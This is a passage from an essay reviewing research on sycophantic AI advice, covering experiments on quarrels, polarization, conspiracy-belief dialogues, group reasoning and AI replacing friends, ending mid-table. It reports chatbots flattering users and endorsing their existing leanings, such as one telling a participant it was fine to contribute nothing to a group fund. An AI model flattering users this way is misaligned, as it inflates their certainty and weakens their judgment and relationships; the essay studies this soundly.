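| Outcome | Agreeable AI compared with a critical one | Agreeable AI compared with a neutral AI or a chat about pets |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | Higher (Cheng and colleagues) | Not reported |
| Willingness to repair a quarrel | Lower (Cheng and colleagues) | Not reported |
| Blame for the other person | Not reported | No rise (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
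| Perspective-taking | Not reported | No fall (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Extremity of political opinions | Higher (Rathje and colleagues) | Higher (Rathje and colleagues) |

Political extremity is the only outcome with a result in both columns. For quarrels, the outcomes that changed were compared with a critic, while those that didn't change were compared with a neutral AI. The choice of comparison may explain the difference, but agreement may also affect some judgments and not others. For example, a woman who didn't invite her brother to a party could become surer that she had done nothing wrong, and less inclined to apologize, without blaming him for being hurt.

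For someone who would otherwise ask a more balanced chatbot rather than a frank friend, the neutral AI is the better comparison, and the evidence of harm is weak. Many people would otherwise think the quarrel over alone. None of the quarrel experiments compared an agreeable AI with thinking alone, so they can't show whether asking one is worse than asking nobody.

### From feeling right to refusing to listen

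Of these outcomes, willingness to repair a quarrel comes closest to tolerance of disagreement, since apologizing and trying to make things better are part of dealing fairly with someone who sees the matter differently. But none of the three statements in the measure is about listening. A man might apologize to his partner just to end the argument, without listening to their side, or he might listen carefully and conclude that he has nothing to apologize for.

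Perspective-taking is close to the part of tolerance that involves taking others seriously, and the study of 1,099 people found no effect on it. Blame is a less direct measure of tolerance, because people can hold someone responsible for a quarrel and still want to hear their explanation.

People who are sure of themselves have less reason to listen, so feeling in the right, certainty and extremity are relevant to the argument. But these are beliefs about oneself or an issue, and the experiments did not test whether they made people listen less. Seeing disagreeable chatbots as biased is closer to intolerance because it is a judgment about a source that disagrees. That source was a chatbot, though, and thinking a source biased did not stop people from responding to its arguments.

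There is fairly strong evidence that an agreeable AI makes people surer of themselves than a critical one does, and more limited evidence that it makes them less willing to make up after a quarrel. These outcomes don't directly show whether it makes them less willing to hear the other side. Researchers could test this by adding a step to the live-chat experiment. After the conversation, they could offer participants an account of a similar quarrel written by someone on the other side, and record who chose to read it and how fairly those readers summarized it. They could also compare people who talked to an agreeable AI, people who talked to a neutral one and people who thought about the quarrel alone, to see whether any loss of interest came from the agreement itself.

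## The case that AI advice moderates people's views

Unlike any of the quarrel experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's study included people who made up their minds without an AI, and its results point in the opposite direction. People who had talked to the study's ordinary chatbot made choices that were closer together than those of people who had decided alone, even though the chatbot flattered them and mostly argued for whatever they were already inclined to do.

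### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Each participant made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier project by other economists, so they couldn't pick tasks that favored a particular result. Some tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a right answer. Others depended on values or taste, such as deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, or what to pay for two bags of coffee. Most of the tasks could affect how much participants or others were paid.

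Participants first read the rules and clicked a button to show which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first, as randomly assigned for each task. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

In one task, three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a group fund. The researchers multiply the total by 1.2 and split it equally among the three. Each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the person who gave it, so each person makes the most money by contributing nothing. But if all three contribute everything, they each get $3.60 instead of the $3 they would have if nobody contributed.

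One participant was leaning toward contributing little. The ordinary chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting, but said everyone would end up with less if they all did it. It suggested a moderate amount and worked out the payoffs when asked. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their instincts and said it was fine to put their own finances first. That participant contributed nothing. The researchers chose these two conversations as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how large the usual effect was.

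To measure that, the researchers compared people who had leaned in opposite directions:

polarization = (average choice of those leaning toward more − average choice of those leaning toward less) ÷ standard deviation of choices made without AI

Suppose that, among people who decide alone, those leaning toward giving a lot put an average of $2.00 into the fund, and those leaning toward giving little put in an average of $1.00. If the standard deviation is $1, polarization is 1.0. A chatbot that pushed both groups further in the direction they were leaning might move the averages to $2.10 and $0.90, raising polarization to 1.2.

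By contrast, the ordinary chatbot reduced polarization. Across all 30 tasks, polarization was 1.03 without AI and about 0.22 lower after a conversation with this chatbot, and each group moved toward the other by about the same amount. In the example, an effect of that size would bring the averages to about $1.89 and $1.10, closing roughly a fifth of the gap. After a conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot, polarization was only 0.03 lower than without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore canceled most of the moderation, but it did not push people further apart than they were without AI.

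The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks allowed only two answers, and someone who has already picked one can move only toward the other, so anything that makes people waver looks like moderation. When the researchers replaced the answers on these tasks with ratings of how sure people were, the overall effect fell to about 0.14, which was still too large to attribute to chance.

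The estimates pointed toward moderation in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only the coffee task showed any real sign of the opposite. The effect was larger among people who use AI at least once a week than among less frequent users. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as other current models, so the result is probably not specific to it.

### What experts predicted

Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. Most (82%) predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers, as did economists and computer scientists. Only six experts predicted both that the chatbot would draw choices together and that its sycophancy would work against this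 effect.

The experts surveyed had read short descriptions of all 30 tasks and still expected polarization, which helps answer the objection that nobody worries about sycophancy in decisions about coffee and tax bills. But their wrong forecast about these tasks doesn't mean they are wrong about quarrels or politics.

### Useful objections among the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. Someone leaning toward keeping their $3 has probably already thought about the risk that the others will contribute nothing, but may not have thought about what happens if all three reason the same way. Several more arguments for keeping the money would tell them little new, but a single argument against it could change their mind, so a chatbot can argue mostly for one side and still move someone toward the other.

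The researchers suggest two further reasons. A little agreement may make people more receptive to the objections that come with it. People may also discount a chatbot's praise, much as an employer discounts good grades from a college where everyone gets them.

Some of the results support this account. In tasks with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. The balance of arguments for and against a person's leaning predicted the effect on choices better than the amount of flattery did. This fits the experiments on gun control and the number puzzle, where information mattered more than praise.

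Other explanations fit the results less well. If people had recoiled from obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated their choices more, but it moderated them less. If the chatbot had just given people more time to think, the effect should have been larger in tasks where they took longer, but it was not. Still, the researchers varied only how sycophantic the chatbot was, not how much useful information it gave, so the account is plausible but unproven.

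The more sycophantic chatbot did have one of the effects that critics fear. It made people surer that their first leaning was in the right direction, which widened the gap in confidence between the two sides by 0.12 standard deviations, while the ordinary chatbot did not widen it. So a very agreeable AI can make people more confident without changing what they do. This may partly explain why studies of choices look more reassuring than studies of how right people feel.

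### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Information from an AI can also weaken much firmer beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo then presented evidence against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This surprised many researchers because, according to influential theories, conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence.

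The researchers told this chatbot to change people's minds, but a chatbot that people ask for advice has no such instruction. The result therefore shows what an AI can do when someone sets it up to disagree, but it is weaker evidence about everyday use.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why the conversations work, using two new experiments with 2,193 people in total. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time and measured how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100:

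| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
| Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

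Only the AI that had to argue without evidence, using stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, was clearly less effective than the standard one. The groups were too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 6 points, so some of the other features may matter a little. But the main result supports Conlon and Schwardmann's account more directly than their own data do, because in this experiment the researchers removed the information and most of the effect disappeared.

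The second experiment added a control group that talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. Of those who started out thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it was more likely false. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

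The researchers also asked participants whether people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the roughly one quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still reduced belief by about 7 points more than the control conversation did. These people evidently remained open to evidence even though their friends and family agreed with them. Many may have been in something like a bubble that good counterevidence had never reached.

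That explanation is incomplete, though, because people who reported having heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as those who had heard few. People who thought the counterarguments they had heard were weak changed their minds less. Participants had also volunteered for online studies, which the most committed believers may not do.

Later work has extended the original finding. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 955 people, in which belief fell by about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short AI dialogues also reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. These theories can be closely tied to prejudice and to religious or ethnic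 identity, which might be expected to make them harder to shift.

### Do people listen to an AI that disagrees?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants talked to an AI that tried to change their minds. The researchers presented it as either an AI or a person. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. If facts accounted for most of the persuasion, we would expect little difference between the two groups.

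Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little hope of changing an AI's. When they argue with a person, they strengthen their own position by thinking of reasons for it. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, because they then argued more. It also shrank when participants received a message they couldn't answer. People who resist less are easier to moderate, but also easier to mislead if the AI is wrong.

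Researchers at the University of Michigan found in 2026 that people discounted an AI that disagreed with them. This is a problem for the case that AI advice moderates people's views, since advice can only moderate people who give its objections some weight.

The two findings are compatible, because people can discount an adviser and still change their minds a little, as they did with the disagreeable chatbot in the gun-control experiment. People may also find it easier to dismiss an AI that merely says they are wrong than one that answers their own reasons with specific evidence, as the AI did in the conspiracy dialogues. If people tend to discount open disagreement, the mild agreeableness of Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot may even have made its objections more persuasive.

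### Moving a choice and respecting an opponent

Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks differ from a quarrel in several ways. Participants had only just read about each decision, so most had little pride invested in their first leaning. The other people involved were anonymous strangers. The chatbot could also be informative, because the task had clear rules whose consequences it could work out, whereas in a quarrel it has only the user's version of events.

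Eight of the 30 tasks, including the group fund, had a moral element, and these come closest to personal advice. In them, the ordinary chatbot reduced polarization by about 0.07 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann correctly say that results on the moral tasks did not differ reliably from the rest, but the data also don't clearly show that the chatbot moderates moral decisions. The researchers expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake, and cite the experiments on quarrels and politics as possible examples.

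A change in someone's choice is also weak evidence of how they regard people who disagree with them. A chatbot might persuade a man to split the cost of a fence with his neighbor even though he still thinks the neighbor is a cheat. Choices could converge simply because everyone got the same suggestion from the same adviser. Nobody in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had to listen to someone who disagreed with them or judge whether that person was reasonable.

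*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring tolerance. In the study, American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one experiment, 1,069 people spent five minutes either asking this chatbot about immigration or chatting with another one about cats and dogs. They then chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and spending three minutes reflecting on their own death, and they had to do whichever they chose.

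Of those who had talked to the AI opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs. This is a modest increase in willingness to hear an opponent out, an outcome that none of the sycophancy experiments measured. In a separate test, people were less reluctant to talk to an AI opponent than to a human one, so a chatbot might reach some people who would refuse to meet the other side in person.

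The effect on feelings did not last. In another experiment, Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot about the environment felt almost 10 points warmer toward Republicans than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later the difference was about 1 point. Lira Luttges and colleagues did not test whether the greater willingness to talk would have faded too, or whether repeated conversations would produce a lasting effect.

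These chatbots seem to have worked by saying things that participants didn't expect from the other side. The chatbots' environmental views were more extreme than those of real partisans, but Democrats' own picture of Republicans was even further from the truth, so talking to the chatbot made it more accurate. Kim and colleagues also used partisan chatbots to challenge what people expect of their opponents. In both studies, however, the researchers told the chatbot to speak for a particular side. When someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister, it usually has no instruction to speak for her.

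### The alternative to asking an AI

Whether AI advice moderates people's views depends on what they would have done without it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the more sycophantic chatbot made almost no difference to polarization compared with deciding alone, but left people's choices about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than talking to the ordinary chatbot did.

People who would otherwise ask nobody have the most to gain from AI advice, since even a biased adviser may mention an objection they had not thought of. There is good evidence for this in practical decisions about money and effort, but none yet for quarrels.

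The ordinary chatbot may moderate people's views less than a more balanced AI would. About 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Across the tasks, each additional percentage point of supportive arguments went with about 0.011 standard deviations less moderation. If that pattern held down to an even split, a balanced chatbot would draw choices together by roughly a further 0.13 standard deviations. This is only a rough estimate, since Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a balanced chatbot. Some evidence suggests people would accept one. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints*, describes research in which people of varied political views, including people with strong conspiracy beliefs, tended to trust news chatbots that gave balanced accounts.

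No experiment here compares an AI with a candid friend. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as persuasive as the chatbot in their study if they could supply comparable evidence. Few could do so for a conspiracy theory, because hardly anyone knows the relevant engineering reports or court records. In a quarrel, a friend is more likely to know the missing facts. A friend who knows both sisters might be able to tell the woman that her sister had tried to call twice that week to apologize. A chatbot could not know this unless the woman already knew and told it.

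## What people gain from reasoning with each other

A friend may know things about a quarrel that a chatbot can't. But people can also gain from arguing with someone who knows no more than they do, because most people find flaws in someone else's argument more easily than in their own. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber built a theory of reasoning around this difference.

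### Lazy speakers and demanding listeners

Reasoning often supplies excuses for whatever a person already thinks, although psychologists have usually assumed that it exists to correct hasty intuitions. Mercier and Sperber explain the excuses by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for argument. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, but they also have to guard against lies and mistakes. Reasons let information pass between people who only half trust each other, because a listener who won't take a speaker's word for something can still accept a reason that he can check for himself.

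If this argumentative theory is right, people should treat their own arguments differently from other people's. Someone trying to persuade looks for points in her own favor. She can also be lazy, as *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) illustrates with a couple choosing between two apartments. Martin prefers the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah could object in many ways, and preparing for all of them would waste his time, so he waits until she says that her own commute would get longer, then points out that she goes to work only twice a week. Listeners have to be more careful because a bad argument could mislead them, but they also need to recognize good arguments to learn from them.

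Someone who thinks alone has nobody to challenge their reasons. They find a few that support what they already believe, don't examine them closely, and may end up more confident than before.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. They had 237 people answer five logic problems and justify each answer. They then showed everyone the same problems again, each with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and let people change their answers. For one problem, they misreported each participant's earlier answer and presented the real answer and argument as someone else's.

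Just over half said afterward that they had noticed the switch, and the researchers set them aside. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers, so they weren't just dismissing whatever a stranger said. In a second experiment, the overall rejection rate was 58%. Some people may have rejected the argument to stay consistent with the answer they thought they had given, but that wouldn't explain why they rejected more of the arguments for wrong answers.

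Listeners are probably less fair when the subject is politics than when it is a logic problem, where nobody has a side to defend. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes research in the journal *Cognition* suggesting that people's political views affect how good an argument seems to them.

### The four-card problem

The best-known evidence that argument corrects mistakes comes from a puzzle by Peter Wason, who also devised the 2-4-6 puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show, say, A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards should someone turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back?

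Most people choose A and 4. But the 4 can't break the rule, whatever letter is behind it. The 7 can, because there might be a vowel on its other side, so the right answer is A and 7.

According to Mercier and Sperber, about 10% of people solve the Wason selection task alone, but in one line of experiments 80% of those who worked in groups got it right. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists experiments with smaller gains from group work, in which success rose from 9% to 70%, from 9% to 50%, and from 20% to 63%.

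The largest collection of such discussions, *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), shows an even smaller gain. It covers 500 online groups of about three people. Participants tried the problem alone, discussed it by text chat for a few minutes, then answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. Paid online workers, who made up nearly all of the sample, went from 11% to 32%. Volunteers from a university psychology department, who wrote more messages, went from 19% to 57%. Nobody tried the problem twice without a discussion in between, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

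Mercier and Sperber argue that the group doesn't simply follow its cleverest member, because in transcripts of these discussions most people give up their answer only once someone has thoroughly convinced them it is wrong. In 44% of the DeliData groups that ended with the right answer, no member had it at the start. One person may see that the 4 is useless and another that the 7 matters, and they need each other to combine the two insights.

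### When discussion helps

Group discussion doesn't always have this effect. In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier (2025) concludes from the research that discussion improves performance when people want the same outcome but disagree about something. The six parents who wanted to close the street outside their school had the same goal, but they didn't disagree about anything.

Massolo and colleagues found a small example of this among 239 Argentine students, who judged whether conclusions followed logically from two statements. Some worked alone and others in groups of three to five. The groups did slightly better overall, but worse when the conclusion was true but didn't follow. An example is the argument that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. This doesn't follow, because both statements could hold even if every writer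 were a famous woman. On the two problems of this type, people working alone averaged 1.22 correct answers and groups averaged 0.99. Perhaps nobody in the group objected because everybody already believed the conclusion. The finding is less certain than the sample size suggests, because the researchers counted each group member as a separate result although a group gave only one answer. In their second study, the difference was too small to be reliable.

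Mercier and Sperber play down the danger of like-minded discussion. They argue that people who agree wouldn't normally start a debate, and that such groups become more extreme mainly in artificial settings where someone makes them talk anyway. Mutz's finding that Americans have gained like-minded discussion partners counts against their argument, since nobody made them have those conversations.

The four-card problem also has an answer that one person can prove to another, unlike most quarrels. If two friends disagree about whether a woman owes her sister an apology, neither can prove the other wrong. Argument might still correct parts of the woman's account, such as whether a remark she calls cruel was a reply to something she had said first. *Thinking together* (2026) lists less tidy tasks in which discussion has helped, including lie detection, medical diagnosis and forecasting political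 events, but these also have right answers that somebody eventually finds out.

Critics of the argumentative theory mostly dispute its account of how reasoning evolved. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, asks what a speaker gains from being biased toward her existing beliefs. She would clearly benefit from making others believe whatever suits her, but the bias only helps her spread what she already believes, true or false. For example, if she convinces everyone that a certain valley is full of food, they may help her gather it or they may eat it all. *The enduring enigma of reason* also questions whether the bias is an adaptation. If these critics are right, Mercier and Sperber have misunderstood why people are biased, but people would still benefit from hearing objections.

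Another criticism, more relevant to quarrels, is that people sometimes give reasons to show whose side they are on. Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that this can even be the main goal, though they doubt that reasoning evolved for it. Someone who tells friends about a quarrel may be looking for allies, and friends who understand this will offer support and keep their objections to themselves, so the person misses the benefits of argument.

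An agreeable chatbot provides conversation without disagreement, which the theory predicts will do the least good. Talking to such a chatbot should be no better than talking to oneself, and perhaps worse, because the reasons seem to come from someone else.

### What else a friend brings

Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister talks to a cousin. He was at the dinner where it happened and remembers who raised her voice first. He also knows that the sister hates apologies by text message and would much rather have a visit. He could call the sister to find out whether she is still angry, and perhaps tell her that the woman feels bad about the quarrel.

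The cousin also has a stake in the outcome, because he will have to sit between the two of them at the next family wedding. This gives him a reason to think carefully. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1979 experiment in which students heard arguments for a new compulsory exam. Those who would have had to take it found strong arguments much more persuasive than weak ones. But a stake can also distort advice. The cousin may want a peaceful wedding so badly that he urges the woman to apologize for something that wasn't her fault.

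He will still be there next month, so if she promises to call her sister, he can ask whether she did, and she'll find it awkward to admit she didn't. He may want her advice one day, and she will know enough about him to be frank.

These advantages depend on people pooling what they know, which they often fail to do. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* cites a meta-analysis of 65 experiments on group decisions. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when each member held different facts than when everyone had all of them. The cousin may never mention who raised her voice first unless the woman asks him what he saw.

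### Perry's defense of friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that people need the unpleasant side of such conversations. Her commentary, *In defense of social friction*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026 alongside Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels. She told *Scientific American* that seeking advice from real people can cause friction, which feels bad, "but we learn from it."

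A man learns how his behavior affects other people when a friend winces at something he has done, or when his partner stays angry for two days. He also learns what it takes to put things right, and that a relationship can survive an argument. If he takes his quarrels to an adviser who nearly always approves, he misses these lessons. Perry worries that people who get a lot of this distorted feedback will gradually know less about how to deal with one another.

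The experiments published alongside her commentary support only part of this. They show that a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot can change someone's willingness to make amends. They didn't measure whether people learn to handle disagreement through friction, or whether they lose that ability when they encounter less friction.

Related research suggests that people do learn something from arguing. Mercier and Sperber cite work by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues, in which people who had debated a topic used better arguments about it afterward. In Massolo and colleagues' second study, 115 students solved the logic problems alone, then in groups, then alone again. The second time alone, they were better at accepting valid arguments for conclusions they found absurd, such as that some wolves fly, though practice alone might have produced the same improvement. Admitting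 that an unwelcome conclusion follows is useful in a quarrel, but it is a very different skill from staying calm under personal criticism.

Others have made similar predictions with no more evidence about people. Heterodox Academy's *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* argues that users who get used to constant validation may come to prefer AI to people and tolerate disagreement less. It reports 2,400 simulated conversations in which a simulated user objected to a chatbot's answer. The chatbot flattered the user in about 10% to more than 50% of its replies, depending on the model. These results suggest where chatbots might not challenge users enough, but no real person took part. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of intellectual humility, which is mildly reassuring.

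Perry's argument also needs a limit, because much friction teaches nothing useful. The Dutch Twitter users who fought over Zwarte Piet mostly traded insults. Mercier's conditions for useful discussion may explain why. The man and his angry partner disagree, but both want to stay together, so each has a reason to work out what the other means. Perry's argument is strongest for friction like theirs, between people who have something to lose by falling out.

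### AI as an opponent

An AI can easily supply the objections that people fail to think of alone. The woman might be too embarrassed to ask her cousin whether she had behaved badly, but she can ask a chatbot at midnight to make the best case for her sister. She can ask again if the first attempt is weak, and nobody will gossip about it. The conspiracy experiments are the best evidence that AI can do this well.

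She has to ask for it, though, because an ordinary chatbot tends to take her side. She could also try a version of the trick that Trouche and colleagues played on their participants, by having the chatbot rewrite her account with the names changed, putting it away for a day and then reading it as if a stranger had sent it. The researchers used no AI and studied only logic problems, so this may not work for a quarrel, but it would at least put her in the position of the demanding listener.

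People may get less practice at arguing when their opponent is an AI, since they tended to argue back less in Tomaino's experiments. In Mercier's apartment example, Sarah's objections help Martin understand what she cares about and respond to it. A user who reads a chatbot's case without replying may learn the other side's arguments but not find out which of her own would survive objections.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, came close to testing whether several AIs could provide a whole debate. He took 100 of the DeliData groups and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's first answer to the four-card problem, then let the agents discuss the problem. He used a DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and a slower mode in which it reasons at length before replying.

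The agents agreed too readily. In the 45 groups where every human member had said something, the people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the chat agents and 96% for the reasoning agents. Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao disguised the problem by replacing the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", almost all the groups of reasoning agents still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

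One of his checks suggests why. Even when the reasoning agents couldn't see one another's messages, 91% of their groups ended up with identical answers. They were copies of the same model and so tended to make the same mistakes. Chat agents agreed in only 31% of groups when they couldn't see one another's messages, but in 87% when they could. Shao tested few models on one puzzle, and agents built from several different models might disagree more. But if someone has five copies of a chatbot debate her quarrel and they all conclude that she was right, their agreement isn't much evidence that she was.

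### Rehearsal and mediation

Practicing a difficult conversation is a more promising use of AI. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues at Stanford University tested a tool called Rehearsal, in which an AI plays the other person in a conflict and lets the user try different replies. Forty people either practiced with it or studied written material on the same approach to conflict. Each then had a real argument with someone working for the researchers. Those who had practiced used about two-thirds fewer aggressive tactics and twice as many cooperative ones.

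The study was small and the argument was staged, but it measured how people behaved with another person, which few experiments on AI advice have done. It also complicates Perry's case, since these people seem to have learned from friction that an AI simulated. But an AI playing a sister knows her only from the user's description. If the woman describes her sister as cold and unreasonable, she'll rehearse for an argument with someone like that, and may be unprepared if her sister bursts into tears.

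A mediator can avoid this problem by hearing from both sides. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought fair discussion could produce agreement. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the statement with the broadest predicted support, the members criticized it, and the language model wrote a new version.

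British participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI could replace a skilled one. More importantly, the group members never argued with one another. Each dealt only with the AI, which gave them an acceptable statement. That may be the best way to draft a policy, but it gives people little practice in listening to opponents.

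Some later projects use AI to bring people closer to an actual conversation. Lira Luttges and colleagues did this with chatbots that played political opponents. Heterodox Academy promotes Sway, a tool for educators that pairs students who disagree and has an AI guide their discussion, though the students still have to do the arguing themselves.

AI may be most useful to people who have nobody else to discuss a problem with. If someone has just moved to a new city, or has quarreled with their only close friend, asking a chatbot doesn't replace a conversation with another person. Even a somewhat flattering chatbot might raise a point they had missed, and a frank one could help them much more.

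### What an AI could take over

An AI could in principle raise objections, test the user's arguments, play the part of the other person, and carry proposals between two people who both agree to use it. Today's chatbots can already do all of this to some degree if someone asks them to or sets them up for it.

Separate knowledge of the situation is harder for a chatbot to provide, but mostly for practical reasons. A chatbot that both sisters used, or that could read the family's messages, would have information that the sisters had not told each other. It might even have enough information about the sister to warn the woman against apologizing by text. But the sisters would lose some privacy, and each might stop being candid with a chatbot that also advised the other. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could also follow up a month later on whether the woman had called.

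But if she hadn't, she could close the app. The cousin's question is awkward because she cares what he thinks of her and because he will enjoy the wedding less if she does nothing. A chatbot won't be at the wedding. The company that runs it has a stake in whether she uses it again, which is different from a stake in whether the sisters make up.

An AI can help the woman prepare to apologize, by helping her see what she did wrong and find the words to admit it, but only her sister can accept the apology, or refuse it and explain why. If Perry is right that people learn to bear disagreement by living through it, the woman will learn most from talking to her sister. But an AI can also make her feel that she doesn't need to have that conversation.

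## Whether asking AI first replaces asking people

After a long talk with a chatbot about her sister, the woman might feel that she has discussed the quarrel enough. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this feeling in early 2026, in the same set of experiments that included their three-week study. This is the closest research has come to testing whether AI advice replaces conversations with friends and family.

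### What people want from friends

In the first study, 228 Americans described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important it would be to get different kinds of support from someone close to them, and others rated the same kinds of support from an AI. People wanted much more understanding and care (effect size 0.77) and much more validation (0.64) from a person than from an AI. They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

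Agreeable chatbots can give people some of the emotional support they most want from friends, as well as information. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either an agreeable AI or a neutral one, then rated the support they had received. The agreeable AI scored higher on understanding and care (0.54) and on validation (0.73), but no higher on practical advice.

In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally go to about their situation, talked to one of the two AIs instead, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand them (an effect of 0.18) and felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26).

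The second result matters more to whether AI replaces people. In the calculation about the sisters, asking a chatbot first did harm only if something other than the advice changed, for example if the woman stopped asking too early. People are likely to stop when they feel they have talked enough. But the researchers didn't check whether anyone then skipped the conversation with their friend. They also compared the agreeable AI only with a neutral one, which may leave people feeling almost as strongly that they have talked enough. If so, the study measured the added effect of flattery but missed most of the effect of consulting an AI.

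### Three weeks with an AI adviser

In the three-week study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about topics they chose from a list, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user was considering something unwise, because flattery could do the most harm there.

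Every week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They remained slightly more inclined to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller among users of the agreeable AI than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). This difference between the groups appeared early and persisted, and it was no larger among people with weaker social ties.

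Users of the agreeable AI also became less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. The researchers think this is because users compared other people with the AI. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but for users of the agreeable AI the difference was only 0.13. The agreeable group didn't feel measurably less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so the difference was apparently smaller because they felt more understood by the AI. The researchers' explanation is less certain than the fall in satisfaction, because they randomly assigned which AI people used but not how understood people felt.

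Users of the agreeable AI did not spend less time with other people (d = −0.03). This is the study's closest measure of behavior, and it is evidence against AI replacing people. But it doesn't track what people discuss, so it would miss a man who still has dinner with his brother every Sunday but no longer talks to him about his marriage.

The study is also limited in what it can show about AI advice in general, because people in the group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys. The weekly measures, including time with others and where people would go for advice, therefore compare the three AIs only with each other. If all three had displaced conversations equally, these comparisons would have shown no difference.

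### Asking a colleague

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared using AI at work with not using it. They recruited 248 Americans in jobs such as research, software and project management. Each participant read ten short scenarios in which they were preparing a presentation due that day. In most scenarios they had done part of the work with an AI, and in one or two they had done it without one. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

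These ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when the scenario included AI. The fall depended on the task, as the approximate averages implied by the researchers' estimates show:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
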